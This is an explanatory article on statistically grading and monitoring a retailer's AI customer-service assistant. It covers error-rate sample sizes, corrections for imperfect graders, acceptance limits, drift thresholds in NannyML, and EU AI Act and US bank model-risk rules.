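A good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 598 replies. The retailer can reduce this risk by grading more replies and tolerating one or two errors.

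| Errors allowed | Replies to grade | Chance that an assistant with 0.1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

In each row, an assistant with a 0.5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. The retailer has to choose the row in advance. If it started with 598 replies and extended the sample to 947 only after finding an error, that assistant's chance of passing would rise to about 7.6%.

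Some samples don't show whether the error rate is above or below the limit. One error in 300 replies, for example, gives an interval from 0.06% to 1.9%, which includes the limit, so the retailer would have to grade more replies.

A team that already grades its output can skip this work. The retailer in the running example records 500 verdicts a day, so it has 14,000 from the first four weeks, of which about 560 (4%) are "wrong". The team only has to compare that 4% with the owner's 0.5%.

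### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Graders make mistakes, whether they are people or language models. Two numbers describe how often. Sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the grader marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of right replies that it marks as right. If the true error rate is π, the grader will report

observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

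π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an automatic grader marks 5% of the assistant's replies as wrong, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected error rate is 0.03/0.78, or 3.8%. In 10,000 replies, about 385 are wrong, and the grader catches 308 of them. It also marks 192 correct replies as wrong, which brings the total marked wrong to 500.

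Specificity matters most when errors are rare. This grader would report a 2% error rate for an assistant that never made a mistake, and about 2.4% for one at the owner's 0.5% limit. A retailer that compared the uncorrected 2.4% with that limit would reject an assistant that meets it.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity were 97%, the same observed 5% would mean a true error rate of 2.6%, and at 96% it would mean 1.3%. To measure specificity, the retailer could run the grader on 500 replies that people have confirmed as right. If the grader marked 10 of them as wrong, the 95% interval for its specificity would be about 96.4% to 98.9%, and the corrected error rate could be from 1.8% to 5.0%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other figures. An estimate this precise is enough to reject this assistant, but it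 would not be enough to approve a good one.

A faster remedy is to have people check only the replies that the grader marks as wrong. In this example, they would check 500 replies and confirm that 308 are wrong. This removes the false positives, so the retailer has to correct only for the errors that the grader missed. Dividing 308 by 0.80, the share of errors that the grader catches, gives 385 errors, or 3.8% again. Checking the 500 replies takes a little over eight hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 167.

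### When the grader shares the mistake

The formula fails when the grader makes the same mistake as the assistant. Suppose the retailer gives the grader the outdated policy document that misled the assistant. The grader then accepts every reply that promises a refund on sale goods, so its sensitivity to this mistake is zero. It passes all the wrong replies, which make up 4% of the total, and wrongly flags its usual 2% of the other 96%, or 1.9% of all replies. The formula still uses a sensitivity of 80%, so it gives an estimated error rate of −0.1%. The retailer would round that up to zero and conclude that the assistant makes no errors.

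The retailer might also reject the repair. The corrected assistant tells customers that sale goods are not refundable, but the grader marks those replies as wrong, so the measured error rate rises even though the assistant has improved.

A grader's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of mistake. A grader may catch 80% of the errors in a test set full of wrong prices and invented product names and still miss every error about sale goods. Using a different company's model as the grader reduces the risk that both models miss the same errors, but not if both are given the same wrong document.

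Human graders can also share the assistant's mistake if they learned the policy from the same page. The safest reference grades come from whoever decides the policy. At the retailer, that person could independently grade 50 of the 300 replies. If they are right about sale goods and both the assistant and the ordinary graders are wrong, about two of the 50 replies will show the disagreement. The retailer can also add deliberately wrong replies to the sample and count how many the graders catch, but this only tests for mistakes someone has already thought of.

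### Grading topics and groups separately

An average can meet the limit while one group of customers gets very poor service. Suppose the retailer has repaired the refund error and the overall error rate is now 0.4%. About 2% of customers write in Spanish, and all the remaining errors are in replies to them. The assistant is then wrong in 20% of its Spanish replies, or 400 a day.

A random sample of 598 replies would contain about 12 in Spanish, too few for a useful estimate of their error rate. If the retailer instead draws 100 Spanish replies and finds 20 errors, the 95% interval for that rate is 13% to 29%.

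Deliberately oversampling a small group distorts the overall average, so the retailer has to weight each group's error rate by its share of traffic:

overall rate = Σ (share of traffic × error rate in the group)

If graders find 20 errors in 100 Spanish replies and none in 500 English ones, pooling the samples gives an error rate of 3.3%. The weighted rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.4%.

Each group adds more replies to grade. Showing that each of 20 groups has an error rate below 0.5% would take at least 11,960 graded replies, or about 200 hours. A looser limit of 5% for each group would take at least 1,180, or about 20 hours, and would still catch a group with a 20% error rate. The retailer could start with the topics where a mistake does the most harm and with customers who are unlikely to complain.

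The check also has to group cases by the characteristic along which the flaw varies. Researchers exposed the racial bias in the health-risk algorithm by comparing how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. An average over all patients would have hidden the difference.

### Setting an acceptance limit

An acceptance limit needs a reason that doesn't depend on the system's past behaviour. The reason can come from harm, law or a comparison.

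To derive a limit from harm, the owner estimates what an error costs and how much loss is bearable. Suppose a reply that wrongly promises a refund costs the retailer $10 on average, including the many cases where the customer never claims it. If the owner is prepared to lose $5,000 a day, the assistant may give 500 wrong replies a day, which is 0.5% of its 100,000 daily replies. At a 4% error rate, wrong replies cost $40,000 a day.

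The calculation first gives a limit on the number of wrong replies, which is then converted to a rate. If traffic grows, the same rate allows more wrong replies. With a million replies a day, an error rate of 0.5% would cost $50,000 a day. To stay within 500 wrong replies, the assistant would need an error rate of 0.05%, and showing that it was below that would take 5,990 graded replies without an error. An owner who sets both a rate and a count has to reconsider the limit when traffic rises, even if the system has not changed.

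*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires limits for high-risk systems but gives no figures, so developers have to choose the figures and justify them. The risk that remains after safeguards must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", and developers must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose.

A comparison with human staff is often the easiest to explain. The retailer could mix 600 replies from its service staff with 600 from the assistant, hide which is which, and have the same people grade them all. If staff were wrong 1.5% of the time, an assistant that was wrong 4% of the time would clearly be worse. But the staff's error rate is also past behaviour, and they may have misstated the policy for years. A rate that was tolerable when staff answered 2,000 messages a day may also not be tolerable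 at 100,000. The comparison therefore gives the owner a reason to require an error rate no higher than 1.5%, but it doesn't establish that 1.5% is low enough.

Vendor guidance can fail to distinguish acceptable performance from acceptable change. AWS's *MLOPS01-BP03 Monitor model adherence to business requirements* advises teams to choose metrics tied to business requirements and define "clear thresholds for acceptable performance". It also warns against failing to set thresholds for "acceptable levels of drift", and suggests automatically generating rules from baseline data to define normal behaviour. A retailer could follow all the advice about drift and still have no limit on wrong replies.

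The owner should set the limit before seeing any graded results, perhaps while the graders are still working. An owner who already knows that the assistant is at 4% will be tempted to find 5% reasonable.

### When nobody can defend a number

Sometimes the harm is too uncertain or disputed to calculate a limit, for example on how many flattering replies a chatbot may give. The owner can still avoid using the launch rate as the limit.

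One approach compares possible repairs. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's idea of acceptable remaining risk with a principle from safety regulation called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would take far more money or effort than it is worth. The retailer would list its options. Correcting the policy document takes an hour and might remove most of the errors, so the retailer should do it. Having people check all 10,000 refund replies a day would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff. The retailer might reasonably decline to do this if it records the reason.

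A weakness of ALARP is that the organisation that would pay for a repair usually also estimates what the repair is worth. A customer who loses $200 because of a wrong promise may value the repair differently.

An owner can also start from extremes. If 4,000 wrong replies a day are clearly too many and 10 are clearly tolerable, only the range between them is in dispute. The owner can set a provisional limit in that range, say 500, with an expiry date. For some faults, such as revealing another customer's address, the owner may prefer to have staff investigate every case instead of setting a rate.

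Until there is a limit, the team can restrict what the system does. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a bank that must use a model before it finishes validating it. The bank might restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely, and tell the people affected about its limitations. The retailer could send refund questions to staff and let the assistant handle everything else.

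### Running both limits side by side

The acceptance limit supplements the control limits, which are still better for detecting recent changes. Most monitoring software can apply both to the same signal.

In the NannyML library, for example, one class computes its limits from the reference data and another, `ConstantThreshold`, returns whatever numbers the team supplies. The documentation demonstrates both on the values 0, 1 and 2. The class based on standard deviations returns limits of −1.45 and 3.45, while the constant one returns the 0.5 and 0.9 that the user typed in. The retailer could monitor its daily error rate twice, once with each of these:

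```
control = nml.thresholds.StandardDeviationThreshold()
acceptance = nml.thresholds.ConstantThreshold(upper=0.015)
```

The constant is 0.015 (1.5%), higher than the acceptance limit of 0.5%, because the number of wrong replies in a daily sample of 500 varies by chance. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 0.5% produces three or more wrong replies in the sample on 46% of days, so a constant of 0.005 would raise an alert almost every other day. With 0.015, an alert requires eight wrong replies, the same number as with control limits for an assistant that launched at 0.5%. The flawed assistant would trigger an alert on the first day.

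The wider margin makes the daily check slow to detect smaller excesses. If the true error rate is 1%, twice what the owner tolerates, the check raises an alert on only about 13% of days. The retailer can add a weekly check of all 3,500 replies graded that week, with an alert at 31 or more errors. An assistant with a 1% error rate would trigger the weekly alert in about three weeks out of four, and one with a 0.5% error rate would trigger it about once in nine years.

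Some methods do not allow a fixed limit; NannyML, for example, ignores any user-supplied threshold for its chi-squared drift test and logs a warning. This matters little here, because an acceptance limit should be set on measured quality. A limit on a drift statistic, whatever its value, only sets how much change the owner will accept.

### A register of accepted flaws

An owner may decide to live with a flaw. A register of accepted flaws separates those decisions from flaws that nobody has noticed, which look identical on a drift detector's dashboard. An entry might look like this:

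| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The assistant omits that refunds on gift-card purchases go back to the card |
| Measured size | 6 of 3,000 graded replies (0.2%), about 200 a day |
| Reason for accepting it | A new payment system will change the rule in March |
| Conditions for reopening | More than 0.4% of replies, or more than 400 a day |
| Accepted by | Head of customer service |
| Review date | 1 March |

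The acceptance should lapse on the review date unless someone renews it. Otherwise a temporary decision can become permanent when the person who made it changes jobs. The limit on the daily count covers cases where traffic grows but the error rate stays the same.

The person who signs needs the authority to pay for a repair and should bear some of the consequences if it isn't made. An engineer who tunes the monitor lacks that authority, doesn't bear those consequences, and has an interest in fewer alerts. The Federal Reserve guidance calls for "effective challenge" of a bank's models by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. It also recommends clear responsibility for each activity and documentation that helps the bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

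Graders can also tag each error that matches an entry in the register, which gives the retailer one rate for known flaws and another for all other errors. A new fault in 0.2% of replies would raise the total error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, still within the owner's limit, but it would stand out in the untagged rate, which had been close to zero.

### Reading the two results together

With both limits in place, each check has one of four outcomes.

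| Drift alert | Acceptance limit | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within | 0.3% wrong at launch and now | Leave the system alone and keep grading on schedule |
| No | Beyond | 4% wrong at launch and now | Treat it as a launch flaw: correct the instructions or documents, restrict the system's use, or have the owner sign a temporary exception |
| Yes | Within | 0.1% wrong at launch, 0.4% now | Look for the cause without urgency, and check topics and groups that the average may hide |
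| Yes | Beyond | 0.3% wrong at launch, 4% now | Treat it as an acute regression: reverse the latest change, then grade the restored version |

If the error rate is too high but the monitor has raised no alert, the flaw has usually been present since launch. A slow decline can also go undetected if the monitor uses a rolling reference period or someone has loosened its threshold. The retailer can tell the two apart by grading some replies from the launch weeks, so it has to keep a random sample of them. A few thousand replies are enough and take up little storage.

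If the detector raises an alert while the error rate is acceptable, someone may have repaired the system. If the error rate has fallen from 4% to 0.4%, the retailer needs a new reference period, and it should grade that period before adopting it.

When the detector raises an alert and the error rate is above the limit, reversing the latest change may not be enough. Reversing the bad edit from the seventh month would stop the alerts but only return the refund assistant's error rate to 4%. Grading the restored version would reveal this.

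### Labour, unforeseen faults and disputes

The procedure takes much less time than continuous grading. At a minute per reply, grading 598 replies once takes about ten hours, while grading 500 a day takes more than 3,000 hours a year. A team that can't grade every day could grade replies from the reference period and repeat this every few months. It would then know whether its baseline was sound, though it would notice new faults late.

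Each case takes longer to check in other fields. If a nurse needed 15 minutes to review a patient's record, 598 cases would take about 150 hours. The AAI Institute's *Model Monitoring*, a guide to engineering practices for the AI Act, suggests algorithms that estimate performance when correct answers are missing, and gives NannyML as its example. Such algorithms can reduce later grading, but they can't replace the check on the reference period, because NannyML's estimates start from known correct answers for that period.

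Graders also find only what they look for. A grader with a checklist about refunds may pass a reply that states the policy correctly but insults the customer. The retailer could have graders read a tenth of the sample without a checklist and note anything that seems wrong. Such faults are easy to overlook. The AAI Institute's guide, for example, lists badly calibrated models, which can be overconfident in their predictions, as one reason that performance degrades over time, although a model can be overconfident from its first day.

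Random samples usually miss very rare faults. If one reply in 100,000 reveals another customer's address, this happens about once a day, but a sample of 598 has only a 0.6% chance of including such a reply. To find these faults, the retailer has to search directly, for example by scanning every reply for addresses or by having people label the most unusual replies, as in Label-Trim.

People may also disagree about the acceptance limit. The sales department may prefer a talkative assistant with 2% errors to a cautious one with 0.5%, and customers have no say in the decision. Control limits are appealing partly because software can compute them without anyone having to settle this disagreement. But a retailer that uses only control limits has in effect accepted the error rate at launch without anyone having to defend that choice.

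### Monitoring duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring against legal requirements, not just against a baseline. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so they can evaluate "the continuous compliance of AI systems" with the Act's requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* quotes the Act's definition of a post-market monitoring system, whose purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, and a serious flaw present at launch creates such a need even if the system's behaviour has not changed since.

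Article 9 is one of those requirements. It obliges providers to judge the remaining risk, evaluate new risks that emerge from monitoring data, and consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Tests must ensure both that a system performs consistently and that it complies with the requirements. These conditions are separate, since an assistant that is wrong 4% of the time every week performs consistently but may still not comply.

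Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor its operation on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a law firm's copy of the text. A summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that they must keep logs for at least six months. A company that deletes its logs after six months can no longer grade the launch period, so it would do well to keep a sample for longer.

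Most of this is not yet in force. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety law. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

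The monitoring duty itself is less clear, because Article 72 is not among the postponed provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some products. But a provider can hardly evaluate compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, so the duty probably has little practical effect until they do.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company's system could therefore have a serious flaw at launch, never change significantly, and stay exempt for as long as it is in use. A shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

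### Guidance for US banks

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The new Federal Reserve text describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. The comparison may reveal "persistent deviations" outside the performance thresholds the bank has set, in which case the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. A flaw present since launch would count as such a deviation if the bank based its thresholds on what it needs from the model, but it would fall inside thresholds computed from the model's own early results.

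The passage on ongoing monitoring focuses more on whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. But it adds that an effective plan may include regularly assessing the model's limitations "at the development stage and over time". Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, which gives them an earlier chance to find a flaw.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover a bank's own version of the refund assistant. The regulators still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for such tools themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced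 that the three agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.
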